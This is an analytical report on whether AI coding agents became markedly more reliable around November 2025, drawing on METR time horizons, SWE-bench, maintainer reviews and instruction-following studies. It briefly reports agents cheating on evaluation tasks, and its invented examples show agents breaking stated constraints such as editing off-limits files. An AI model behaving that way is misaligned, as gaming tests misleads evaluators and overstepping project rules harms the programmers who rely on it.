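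Scoring does not explain every jump, however. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that models suddenly got better at two exams once their error in predicting text fell below a certain level. The improvement was just as abrupt on measures that gave credit for the probability a model assigned to the right answer. But Berti and colleagues describe a study by Sun and Wang that tested thousands of models on twelve benchmarks and found no sharp transition on any of them as models grew.

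Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) offer a way to reconcile these findings in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They trained hundreds of small models, and those of the same size differed only in their random starting points and the order of their training data. At some sizes, the models split into those that had learned a skill and those that had not, with few in between. The share of successful models rose gradually with size. One model could therefore perform much better than a slightly smaller one, even though the chance of learning the skill had risen only a little. Users of a commercial model see only the version the company releases, so they might see a sudden jump even if the company's chances of producing such a model had been rising for months.

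These experiments are only a loose guide to what happened in November 2025, because they mostly compare models of different sizes, or one model at different stages of training. Successive commercial releases can differ in size, data, reinforcement learning and harness all at once.

### How to tell a threshold from a jump

The cleanest test would be to run the same tasks many times with the old and new models in the same harness. If the November models were only a small improvement that crossed a threshold, measures that give partial credit, such as the share of tests passed or the number of corrections needed, should have improved about as much as they did with earlier releases. Programmers' records of the time they spent instructing, checking and redoing work should show that delegation went from slightly slower than manual work to slightly faster. People with long tasks that are easy to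 check should have reached that point first, and people for whom a missed bug is serious should have reached it later or not at all.

In a jump, several such measures would break from their earlier trends at the same release, by more than the normal variation between runs. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) applies this idea to small models and treats simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures as evidence of a real reorganization inside the model. If earlier releases had each halved the error rate per step and one in November cut it to a tenth, compounding could not explain the difference. Showing that progress had sped up would take longer, because it requires a steeper trend over several later releases.

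A benchmark that scores each task only as a pass or a fail cannot show alone whether models improved a little or a lot. The score can rise steeply when models get modestly better at each step of a task, and it can barely rise after a large improvement if older models already passed most of the tasks.

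## Whether benchmarks show a jump in November 2025

The companies' own test scores show mostly small gains for the November models. METR's time horizons, which measure how long a task an agent can complete, show a larger gain for Opus 4.5, mainly on tasks that would take a person several hours. Even that gain was close to the pace at which the best models had been improving since 2024. The measurements are too imprecise to rule out a modest jump, but they provide little evidence that agents began to succeed almost all the time.

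### The scores at release

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bug reports from open-source projects. The model gets the report and the project's code, and its fix counts only if it passes the project's tests. Google reported a score of 76.2% for Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI 77.9% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Anthropic 80.9% for Opus 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 had already reached 77.2% in September.

Codex-Max therefore fixed three or four more bugs, and Opus 4.5 fixed 18 or 19 more, than Sonnet 4.5. Between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, Anthropic cut the share of unfixed bugs from 22.8% to 19.1%, or by about a sixth. With only 500 bugs, each score has a margin of error of about three and a half points either way. All the models were tested on the same bugs, so comparisons between them are somewhat more precise, but a lead of less than one point is still too small to show that one model is better.

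These scores fit Willison's description of the models as incremental improvements. But they are weak evidence, because the older models already solved most of the tasks and some of the remaining tasks were unfair. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark in February 2026. Its audit of tasks that its models kept failing found that many had tests that rejected correct fixes. OpenAI also found that leading models could reproduce some of the published solutions from memory. A difference of a few points near 80% could come from skill, memory or luck with faulty tests.

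Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on command-line tasks, shows a bigger change. Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.8%, Gemini 3 Pro 54.2% and Codex-Max 58.1%. A rise of 15 points in under two months looks more like a jump. But the companies chose their own harnesses and settings, and scores on this kind of benchmark are especially sensitive to the harness.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Most benchmarks report the share of tasks a model solves, which is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the tasks are. METR uses human working time as the scale of difficulty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which has five steps:

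1. METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They range from a few seconds of human work to about 30 hours, and a computer can score the results.
2. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, do the tasks against the clock. METR averages the times of those who succeed, using the geometric mean so that one very slow attempt has less influence. According to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, METR had no usable times for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's value instead.
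3. The agent attempts each task several times. Reviewers look for runs in which it cheated, and count those as failures.
4. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time the task takes a person.
5. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it crosses 80%.

The curve is logistic. If *t* is the human time for a task and *h* is the agent's 50% horizon, the chance of success is 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β). The number β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With β = 1, an agent with a two-hour horizon would complete 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. With β = 0.5, the figures would be 67% and 33%. Two agents can therefore have the same 50% horizon but differ a good deal on short tasks.

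The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long a task takes a person, and agents are usually several times faster. The agent's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

The human times also come from people new to the project, whom METR compares to a new hire or a freelancer. A programmer who knows a codebase well might make the same change in much less time, so a "four-hour" task on this scale could be a shorter job for someone like Willison working on his own software.

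### The November estimates

| Model | Released in 2025 | Original 50% horizon, minutes | Revised, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 (117 to 480) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September | 122 (59 to 252) | none given |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November | 173 (81 to 411) | none given |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 (170 to 729) |

The table gives the figures in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, which introduced a larger set of tasks and new testing software. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. The interval for Opus 4.5 originally ran from under two hours to 21 hours because METR had only 14 tasks of eight hours or longer. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR attributed the upper end to limited data. Version 1.1 increased the number of these long tasks to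 31, although people had completed only five of them under timed conditions.

OpenAI's model, Codex-Max, showed no jump. METR evaluated it for its release, put its horizon at 162 minutes (the later figure is 173) and called this an "on-trend improvement" over GPT-5. The result was between what METR would have predicted if horizons doubled every seven months and if they doubled every four months. METR's staff also found the model only mildly better than GPT-5 in their own use.

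METR checked whether it had underrated the model. Leaving out seven faulty tasks raised the model's horizon to 208 minutes, but raised GPT-5's by the same proportion. If METR had counted the runs in which the model cheated as successes, the horizon would have been 230 minutes. In OpenAI's own Codex harness, the estimated horizon fell to less than an hour. METR suspected that OpenAI had designed Codex for a different kind of work, so these numbers may not predict how well Codex works for a programmer, who can answer its questions and correct its mistakes.

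Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 is a better candidate for a jump. On METR's original estimates, Opus 4 reached 86 minutes in May 2025, Opus 4.1 reached 114 in August and Sonnet 4.5 reached 122 in September. Eight weeks later, Opus 4.5 reached 289, 2.4 times as long as Sonnet 4.5. Someone who used only Anthropic's models would have seen slow progress all summer and then a big step.

However, the size of that step depends on the testing software. Before changing its tasks, METR ran both models on the original set with the new software. Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes and Opus 4.5's fell from 289 to 270, which reduced the ratio between them to 1.6. METR considers differences of this size compatible with chance, and they are a reason not to rely on the ratio between any two models.

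### Compared with the trend

The seven-month doubling time from METR's first study covers models going back to 2019, and progress has been faster among more recent models. On the original tasks, the doubling time was 165 days for models released since 2023 and 109 days for those released since 2024. On the revised tasks, it was 131 and 89 days.

GPT-5 had the longest horizon before November, and Opus 4.5 came out 109 days after it. On the original tasks, the record slightly more than doubled in that time, from 138 to 289 minutes, as expected from the 109-day doubling time. On the revised tasks, it rose by half, from 214 to 320 minutes. It should have more than doubled at a doubling time of 89 days, and it would have risen by nearly half even at the old doubling time of seven months.

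Neither version puts Opus 4.5 above the recent trend for the best available models. METR included these models when it calculated the trend, which makes each of them look closer to the trend, but a sharp break should still stand out.

The figures suggest that progress sped up, but earlier than November 2025. *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimates that time horizons are growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. Some of this apparent speedup depends on the choice of tasks. When METR changed its task set, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

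*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined another weakness, which is that METR treats human completion times as exact. Allowing for uncertainty in those times changed the estimated doubling time by less than 10%. The horizons themselves are less certain. If the human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would shift up or down by a factor of 2.3. Such an error would affect every model equally and leave the trend unchanged, so METR's data is better for measuring how fast agents improved than for estimating how long a job a programmer could hand over in November.

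In March 2026, METR also removed a mistaken penalty on steep curves from its fitting procedure. The penalty had made all the curves slightly too shallow. For strong models, a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task, so their horizons were too high. The correction lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which quotes METR's figures from early 2026, lists Opus 4.5 at about 4.9 hours, almost back to the original estimate.

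On the same list, GPT-5.2, OpenAI's December model, has a time horizon of about 5.9 hours. This is relevant to which OpenAI model Willison should have named. The figure is twice the original estimate for Codex-Max, released three weeks earlier, but the two numbers come from different sets of tasks. If the change of tasks raised Codex-Max's horizon by as much as it raised GPT-5's, the increase was from about 4.5 hours to 5.9. Even so, METR's results agree with the programmers who noticed more of a difference with GPT-5.2 than with GPT-5.1.

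### What the curves imply for particular tasks

A longer horizon does not necessarily mean fewer failures on everyday work. When METR first measured Opus 4.5, its 50% horizon had grown a great deal, but its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, which The Decoder described as about the same as for older models.

The two horizons determine the whole curve, because β equals ln(4) divided by the natural logarithm of their ratio. For Opus 4.5, the ratio of 289 to 27 is 10.7, so β is 0.585. For a four-hour (240-minute) task, (240/289)^0.585 is 0.897, so the chance of success is 1/1.897, or 53%. The table shows the results of the same calculation for all four models, using an 80% horizon of about 21 minutes for Sonnet 4.5. A four-minute error in that horizon would change Sonnet 4.5's results by at most about two percentage points.

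| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Success on a 30-minute task | Success on a four-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 26 minutes | 78% | 39% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 162 minutes | 30 minutes | 80% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 21 minutes | 75% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 27 minutes | 79% | 53% |

On half-hour tasks, all four models are within five points of one another, and a programmer would have had to try hundreds of tasks to notice the difference. On four-hour tasks, Opus 4.5 is clearly ahead. It would have finished about half of them, and Sonnet 4.5 a little over a third. OpenAI's models differ by only two or three points at either length.

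Taken at face value, this gain on the longest tasks fits Willison's January claim about harder problems better than his April version. An agent that fails at a fifth of half-hour tasks does not meet the April standard of "almost all of the time". On METR's curve, Opus 4.5 reaches 95% success only on tasks that take a person about two minutes. However, METR tests whether an agent can solve a problem unaided, while Willison was describing an agent that a programmer instructs and corrects.

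Success on a one-hour task rises from about 64% with Sonnet 4.5 to 71% with Opus 4.5. In the earlier example of a programmer with an hour's work, delegating began to save time at just over 71%. The figures in that example were invented, so the match is a coincidence, but a gain of the size METR measured could be enough to change whether a programmer delegates.

The intervals allow very different conclusions. If each curve keeps its slope but the 50% horizon moves to either end of its interval, the success rate on a four-hour task ranges from 25% to 51% for Sonnet 4.5 and from 39% to 73% for Opus 4.5. These ranges overlap, but the difference between the models could still be real. Much of the uncertainty comes from which tasks METR happened to choose, and METR points out that this affects its measurements of different models in much the same way. An unusually easy set of tasks would make both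 models look better than they are.

The slopes are a more serious problem. The two Claude curves cross at about ten minutes, so the calculation implies that Opus 4.5 does worse than Sonnet 4.5 on shorter tasks. This is more likely a side effect of a few failures on easy tasks than a real difference. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so when a model fails one, the whole fitted curve becomes flatter. METR found that this tends to lower 80% horizons and raise 50% horizons. For recent models, other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

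METR also tried giving every model the same slope, which predicted results on unseen tasks better than fitting a separate slope to each model. If both Claude models keep their 50% horizons but share a slope of 0.7, about midway between their own, success rises from 73% to 83% on a half-hour task and from 38% to 53% on a four-hour task. The gain on the four-hour task is about the same as before, but the gain on the half-hour task is ten points instead of four. Opus 4.5 would then fail more than a third less often on half-hour tasks, which a regular user might well notice.

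Nguyen and Fithian found another reason to give the 80% horizons little weight. They reanalyzed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that tasks get steadily harder for AI as they take people longer. Difficulty rose steadily over most of the range, but it was nearly flat for tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The 80% horizons of all four models are in or at the edge of this flat stretch, so the difference between 21 and 27 minutes is very weak evidence of which model is more dependable.

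The gain on long tasks is therefore the more certain result. Opus 4.5 may also have been noticeably better at the short jobs that make up much of a programmer's day, but that depends on which curve is used, and METR's data is not enough to determine which is right.

### Time horizons in late 2026

The measurements became less certain soon after November. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and METR estimated its 50% horizon at about 12 hours. This was up from about five hours two and a half months earlier, a bigger step than the one in November, but the interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, explains the uncertainty in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The task set had 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take people longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

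To find the point where success falls to 50%, METR needs plenty of tasks on both sides of it. When a model can do nearly everything in the set, the result depends on a handful of hard tasks. METR recalculated the horizon of Opus 4.6 using only tasks it had never made public, and the estimate dropped from 12 hours to just over seven. Most of the difference came from a few public tasks in AI research engineering. Anthropic said it had not trained on them, and METR thought the high scores were probably genuine.

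Errors in the estimated human times also matter more for the longest tasks. METR is more likely to have overestimated the times for tasks with the longest estimates, just as the top scorers on a noisy exam are more likely to have been lucky. METR estimated that correcting for this might reduce the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%, but considered the adjustment very uncertain. It found no substantial effect for models before Opus 4.5.

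METR acknowledged in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that even the enlarged set of tasks was nearly exhausted. In May, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos to its chart, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Replacing the tasks was hard. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* reproduces a METR employee's reply to a critic, which mentions a new set of long tasks that METR built with Epoch AI. Models seem to have mastered part of the set before it was finished. The employee added that money was not the only obstacle to making long tasks.

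It is also unclear whether a very long task is really one task or many smaller ones. Cotra observes that several people can't usefully split the debugging of one failing test, because each step depends on the last, but that a month-long project can usually be divided into smaller pieces. If agents can do each piece and keep good enough records, their horizon might grow very quickly from then on, or stop meaning much. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, since splitting up a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

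METR published its replacement on November 20, 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents results from the new evaluations, which include much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A work week is about eight times the horizon METR gave Opus 4.5, although the tasks differ.

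The new evaluations also include work that no computer can score. In one, models designed tests for AI systems. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. It is unsurprising that models' coding has improved faster than their judgment, since much of the recent progress came from reinforcement learning.

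METR had warned in its Codex-Max evaluation that agents tend to do better on benchmarks than in messier real work, and its early-2025 experiment had found little or no benefit for experienced programmers even on short tasks. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is now enormous. In Naam's comparison, horizons at 80% success extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's data on how its staff use AI, and 41 times as long as those from Google's. The extrapolated figures came from a formula based on a different index of AI ability, not from METR's tests of those models, so the exact ratios deserve little weight.

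OpenAI's data are more directly comparable with METR's. The company estimated that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Opus 4.5, nearly a year older, had a fitted success rate of 53% on METR's four-hour tasks.

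## What it means for an agent to follow instructions reliably

METR's test results and OpenAI's figures from its own staff are success rates for agents working alone. Willison's April claim is about an agent working for a programmer, and whether it is true depends on what counts as doing "what you told it to do". An agent can write working code that nobody asked for, or build the right feature in a way the project forbids.

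### Five things "reliably" can mean

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to add a button that downloads a customer's orders as a spreadsheet. The project has a file of standing instructions, one of which bans new outside libraries. The programmer might call the agent reliable because:

- the code runs, which means that it doesn't crash and that it passes its tests
- the code does what the programmer asked
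- the agent keeps to the constraints that the programmer or the project has stated
- the agent does equally well every time it gets the same request
- the code is fit to maintain, so other programmers can understand it and build on it

Any of these can be true while another is false. The table gives an invented example for each pair.

| What goes right | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The code runs | It isn't what the programmer asked for | The button downloads a valid spreadsheet of every customer's orders |
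| The code runs | It breaks a stated constraint | The download passes the tests, but the agent installed a new library |
| The code runs | It doesn't run every time | Monday's version works, but the same request on Tuesday gives one that crashes if a customer has no orders |
| The code runs | It is hard to maintain | The agent pasted the same 200 lines into three pages |
| The code does what the programmer asked | It breaks a stated constraint | The spreadsheet is right, but the agent also edited a payment file that the instructions put off limits |
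| The code does what the programmer asked | It doesn't do so every time | Four runs in five include canceled orders, as requested, and the fifth leaves them out |
| The code does what the programmer asked | It is hard to maintain | The button is right, but the code ignores how the rest of the project handles downloads |
| The agent keeps to the constraints | It doesn't do so every time | The agent obeys a ban until a summary of the long conversation omits it |
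| The agent keeps to the constraints | The code is hard to maintain | The agent breaks no written rule, but it writes the same tax rate into a dozen files |
| The agent does the same every time | The code is hard to maintain | Five runs all give the same working but tangled code |

Tests can also mislead by being too narrow or too weak. OpenAI explains that some tests in SWE-bench Verified reject correct fixes because developers wrote them to check one specific change. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines agents' fixes for slow code, all accepted by the projects, and finds that for most of these fixes, the accompanying tests also pass on the unfixed code.

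Sometimes an agent should leave the code unchanged. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) measures how often agents submit a patch with no meaningful changes, which is correct if someone has already resolved the reported problem but wrong if the fix is only partial.

Willison's wording is closest to "the code does what the programmer asked". But a programmer has also "told" the agent everything in the project's instructions file, and "almost all of the time" could mean across different jobs or across repeated attempts at one job. Researchers have measured several of these separately and found quite different results.

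### Would maintainers accept the code?

The maintainers of an open-source project decide which changes to merge, or accept into its code. They consider whether a patch solves the problem and whether they want to maintain it afterwards. METR (2026) paid four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 patches by AI agents, without telling them who or what had written each one. The patches covered 95 bug reports and came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

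Maintainers do not always agree with one another, so METR also had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the acceptance rate for ag
ents' test-passing patches was only about 50%. Models scored on average 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged their patches than when automatic tests did.

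The maintainers rejected some patches for poor style or for ignoring the project's standards. Others broke code elsewhere or did not solve the reported problem. The Decoder stresses that many of the rejections were for such functional errors, not just style. METR had asked maintainers to overlook missing tests, which made the patches easier to accept.

Given these results, an 80% benchmark score should not be read as 80% finished work. They are weaker evidence about the November claim, because the newest model in the study was the one before Opus 4.5 and each agent got a single attempt. METR says that better prompting and feedback could probably fix many of the problems. A programmer using Claude Code can reply that the function belongs in another file, and the agent will move it. Nachuma and Zibran (2026), in *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, found that agents' pull requests succeed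 when the agent responds to reviewers' comments and the work converges on what the reviewers expect.

Newer models may solve more problems without writing cleaner code. *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (Sun, Ståhl and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, with Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in the same harness. Out of 300 bugs, the older model fixed 108 and the newer one 133. On the 71 bugs that both models fixed, two programs that check for security, reliability and maintenance problems found no consistent improvement in the newer model's patches. A similar comparison of two DeepSeek models gave the same result. The bugs were mostly small, and the prompt did not ask for clean code, so a larger project might have shown a difference.

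These figures also imply that Opus 4.6 failed on 37 bugs that Sonnet 4 had fixed. Some of these failures were probably due to chance, and the study's limit of 50 cents per bug may have caused others. A programmer who upgrades to a better model may still find that it fails at something the old one could do.

FrontierCode, a benchmark by the company Cognition, tries to measure acceptability directly. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 open-source maintainers defined what "mergeable" means in their own projects, with about 40 hours of work on each task. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes grading that combines hidden tests with the maintainers' checklist, which covers correct behavior, damage to existing features, style and the project's conventions.

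In Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 42.8%. A patch that fails an essential requirement gets zero, and the rest get partial credit, so these scores are not the percentages of patches that a maintainer would merge. Cognition chose difficult tasks, and it sells its own coding agent, Devin. But even though these models are almost a year newer than Opus 4.5, Cognition reports that models still struggle to work out what users intend and to respect unwritten constraints.

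### Do agents keep to written rules?

*Harness-IF* (Huang, Que et al., 2026) tested how well 12 models, nearly all of them newer than Opus 4.5, follow written rules. Each of its 60 coding tasks came with 25 to 35 rules on matters such as code style, the order of work and which tools to use. The rules appeared where an agent would find them in practice, including the project's instructions file and the user's messages. Each model did every task three times, and the benchmark scored every applicable rule separately.

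Claude Opus 4.7 did best, following the rules 85.9% of the time. The lowest score was 72.1%. But an agent may comply with a rule only because it would have done the same thing anyway, so the researchers also ran tasks without the rules to see what models did by default. Every model did worse on rules that went against the default behavior, by 3.6 to 7.4 percentage points, and the best score on those rules was 78.6%.

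A programmer who gives an agent ten rules wants it to follow all of them. If the agent has an independent 85.9% chance of following each rule, it will follow all ten only 22% of the time. To follow all ten 95% of the time, it would need to follow each one about 99.5% of the time. Real failures tend to cluster on the harder rules, so the true figure is probably higher than 22%, but it would still be far from "almost all of the time".

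About 77% of the failures were omissions, in which the agent didn't do something a rule required, such as verify its work. Only 21% involved rules against doing something. The gap is mainly because the tasks had many more rules of the first kind, as agents broke the two kinds at similar rates. Omissions are easy to overlook in a review because the code itself may be fine.

The percentages are rough. A language model helped decide 87% of the verdicts, and in an earlier check it agreed with human judges only 69% of the time. When the researchers changed the judge, only 62% of the verdicts stayed the same. They had also chosen tasks partly because those tasks separated strong models from weak ones. The gap on rules that go against a model's habits is more trustworthy, because it was even larger among the rules that a computer could check without a language model.

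Huang and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment with nine older models in which two instructions conflicted. On average, the models gave equal priority to the user's message, the project's instructions file and the system prompt, which is the standing text that an agent's developer supplies. An agent may therefore disregard a programmer's latest request because it is following an older instruction, and it's unclear whether that counts as doing what the programmer said.

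Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, collected 6,541 commits (saved sets of changes) by Copilot, Claude Code and Codex from 268 real projects that had instruction files. They had a language model write small programs to check whether each commit followed the instructions in force at the time. A program could check, for example, that function names followed a certain pattern, but not that the agent had run a particular tool, because running a tool leaves no trace in the files.

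On average, the agents followed an instruction in 59.8% of the commits to which it applied. But few instructions were close to that average, since agents followed 54.4% of them every time and never followed 37.3%. The average was 66.0% for Copilot, 52.2% for Claude Code and 51.2% for Codex.

If this pattern is real, it is easier to deal with than random disobedience, because a programmer who sees that an agent always ignores a certain rule can reword it or have a program enforce it. But the pattern may be partly an artifact. Half of the instructions applied to three commits or fewer, and a quarter applied to just one, which can only give a score of 0% or 100%. Even among instructions with at least five commits, though, 86% scored at one extreme or the other. Faulty checking programs are a bigger concern. When the researchers inspected a sample of these programs by hand, only 71% checked the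 right thing, and a program that checks the wrong thing can easily pass or fail every commit. The commits may also predate the November models, so the study is better evidence that instructions files are not binding than of how well Opus 4.5 obeyed them.

### Does the agent succeed every time?

Agents with the same average success rate can behave very differently. One might always solve the same 80% of tasks and always fail the rest, while another might have an 80% chance of solving each task. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set out to measure such differences separately from ability, borrowing ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures are dangerous.

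The study covered 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, counting GPT-5.2 twice because it was run at two settings. They included Claude Opus 4.5 and the later Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The agents worked on two benchmarks. GAIA's 165 questions for a general assistant require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, including refunds and booking changes. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the study used the remaining 26.

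Each agent did every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers then repeated the tasks with reworded instructions, with reformatted data, and with tools that failed at random 20% of the time. They also asked the agents how confident they were in their answers. They calculated twelve metrics from these results.

| Property | What the metric measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome on repeated runs | Low for all models |
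| | Same mix of actions | Fairly high |
| | Same order of actions | Much lower than for the mix |
| | Similar cost and time | Varied widely, especially on GAIA |
| Robustness | Success despite tool failures | Near the maximum for most models |
| | Success despite changed data formats | Near the maximum for most models |
| | Success despite reworded instructions | Varied by model, with modest gains in the newest |
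| Predictability | Confidence matches the success rate | Clearly better in recent models |
| | Confidence is higher on successes than on failures | Better on τ-bench, not on GAIA |
| | Overall accuracy of the confidence ratings (the Brier score) | Represents predictability in the overall score |
| Safety | Share of tasks with no broken constraint | Clearly better in recent models |
| | Severity of the violations that occur | Mostly low to moderate |

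Outcome consistency is the metric closest to "every time". If an agent solves a task in a share *p* of its runs, its consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)², and its overall score is the average over all tasks. An agent that solves a task in four runs out of five (*p* = 0.8) has a consistency of 0.36 on that task. Five successes out of five would give 1, and three out of five only 0.04.

A single failure lowers the score sharply because the score falls to zero as the success rate approaches 50%, where outcomes are least predictable. Five failures out of five also score 1, since the outcome is perfectly predictable, so a high score does not mean that the agent performs well. The measure is also crude with only five runs, since an agent with a 50% chance of success on each run would score 0.2 on average instead of zero.

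How reliable an agent seems to a user depends on whether they need it to succeed once or every time. An agent with an 80% chance of success on each run will succeed at least once in five runs 99.97% of the time, but it will succeed in all five only 33% of the time. An agent with a 97% chance can seem nearly perfect to someone who makes each request once, but it will succeed in all five runs only 86% of the time.

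Rabanser and colleagues found that overall reliability had risen only slightly over 24 months of new models, even though the models had become much more accurate. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a more capable model has more ways of attempting a task.

The overall score is an average of consistency, robustness and predictability, and outcome consistency makes up only a ninth of it. An agent loses points for taking a different route to the right answer, which most programmers would not mind. The researchers left safety out of the average so that good behavior elsewhere could not hide a rare disaster. But safety includes the metric closest to following instructions: how often an agent respects its constraints, such as verifying a customer's identity. Recent models did markedly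 better on that metric. Agents may therefore have become better at obeying rules, at least in customer service, even though overall reliability rose little.

Neither benchmark is about coding, and the researchers used one harness for each. They plan to test Claude Code and Codex later. The study also can't show what happened in November specifically, because it includes no Anthropic model between Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.5 and skips GPT-5 and GPT-5.1.

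Low consistency on hard questions is also weak evidence about consistency on easy jobs. An agent that succeeds in 95% of its runs scores at least 0.81 on outcome consistency, because it fails too rarely for its results to vary much. If Willison's agents got about 95% of his everyday jobs right, they must also have been fairly consistent on those jobs, however they would have done on GAIA.

The researchers write that coding assistants have spread "despite imperfect reliability" because a person reviews the work before it takes effect and catches the failures. In their view, an agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten could be useful as an assistant but unacceptable if it works on its own.

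Nearly a year after the November models, agents working unaided were still far from succeeding "almost all of the time". *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that the company's research agents had an unaided success rate of 46% in October 2026, up from 23% in March. The rate varied widely by type of work, from 79% for tasks that involved monitoring training runs to 25% for those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

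### What the November claim can mean

The claim is most believable if it means that the code usually ran and did what the programmer asked, on everyday tasks that the programmer described well and then checked. Willison's examples on the podcast fit this reading. He said that a programmer can tell an agent to rename a variable, reorganize some code or add a line in a certain place, and the agent will simply do it. Success is easy to define and check for requests like these.

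Checking also makes an agent seem more reliable than it is on its own. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of success on each attempt, and the programmer notices a failure and asks again. The agent will finish the job within two attempts 96% of the time and within three 99%. If the agent instead always solves the same 80% of jobs and fails the rest, asking again doesn't help. The consistency formula gives the erratic agent 0.36 and the predictable one a perfect 1, yet the erratic agent is more useful to someone who checks every result. The predictable agent is better for unattended work, once people have learned which jobs to give it.

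The evidence does not support Willison's claim if it means that agents keep every standing rule or succeed on every run. Even models from 2026 missed at least one rule in seven on Harness-IF. These studies also provide no good evidence that agents became much better at following instructions in November 2025, because none compares Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.1 with the model just before it. Willison's impression that they did may be right, but it rests on his experience and that of other programmers.

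The claim is weakest when applied to whether code is fit to maintain, and Willison did not apply it that way. He said on the podcast that he could now spend an hour producing a library, with documentation and tests, that looked like several weeks' work. He thought it was probably good but was not confident in it because he had not yet used it. When he chooses other people's software, he cares most that they have used it for months.

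## The model, the tool or the holidays: what caused the change

Programmers who found their agents much more dependable that winter usually credited the new models. But at about the same time, Anthropic and OpenAI were updating their harnesses, Anthropic cut the price of its strongest model by two-thirds, and many programmers then had two weeks off to experiment. The available comparisons suggest that Opus 4.5 was better than its predecessor in the same harness, and that it gained more from Claude Code than older models did. The price cut and the holidays mostly help explain why so many people noticed at once.

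### What the companies said they had improved

Anthropic emphasized judgment and efficiency in its announcement of Opus 4.5. Its testers found that the model could handle ambiguous requests without extra guidance. A model that correctly guesses what a vague request means will seem to follow instructions better, even if the programmer's instructions are no clearer. The company behind the coding agent Junie said that Opus 4.5 needed fewer steps and followed instructions more effectively. Another customer reported 50% to 75% fewer errors in tool calls and in building and checking code.

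If those errors ruined whole runs, a cut of that size would raise an agent's success rate in the earlier example of a 50-step task from 36% to between 61% and 78%. But agents recover from many such errors, and Anthropic chose which customers to quote.

Anthropic introduced an effort setting with Opus 4.5 that controls how much work the model puts into a problem. At medium effort, Opus 4.5 matched Sonnet 4.5's best score on SWE-bench Verified with 76% fewer output tokens, and at the highest setting it beat that score with 48% fewer. A programmer would wait less for each answer, and more of a long job would fit into the context window.

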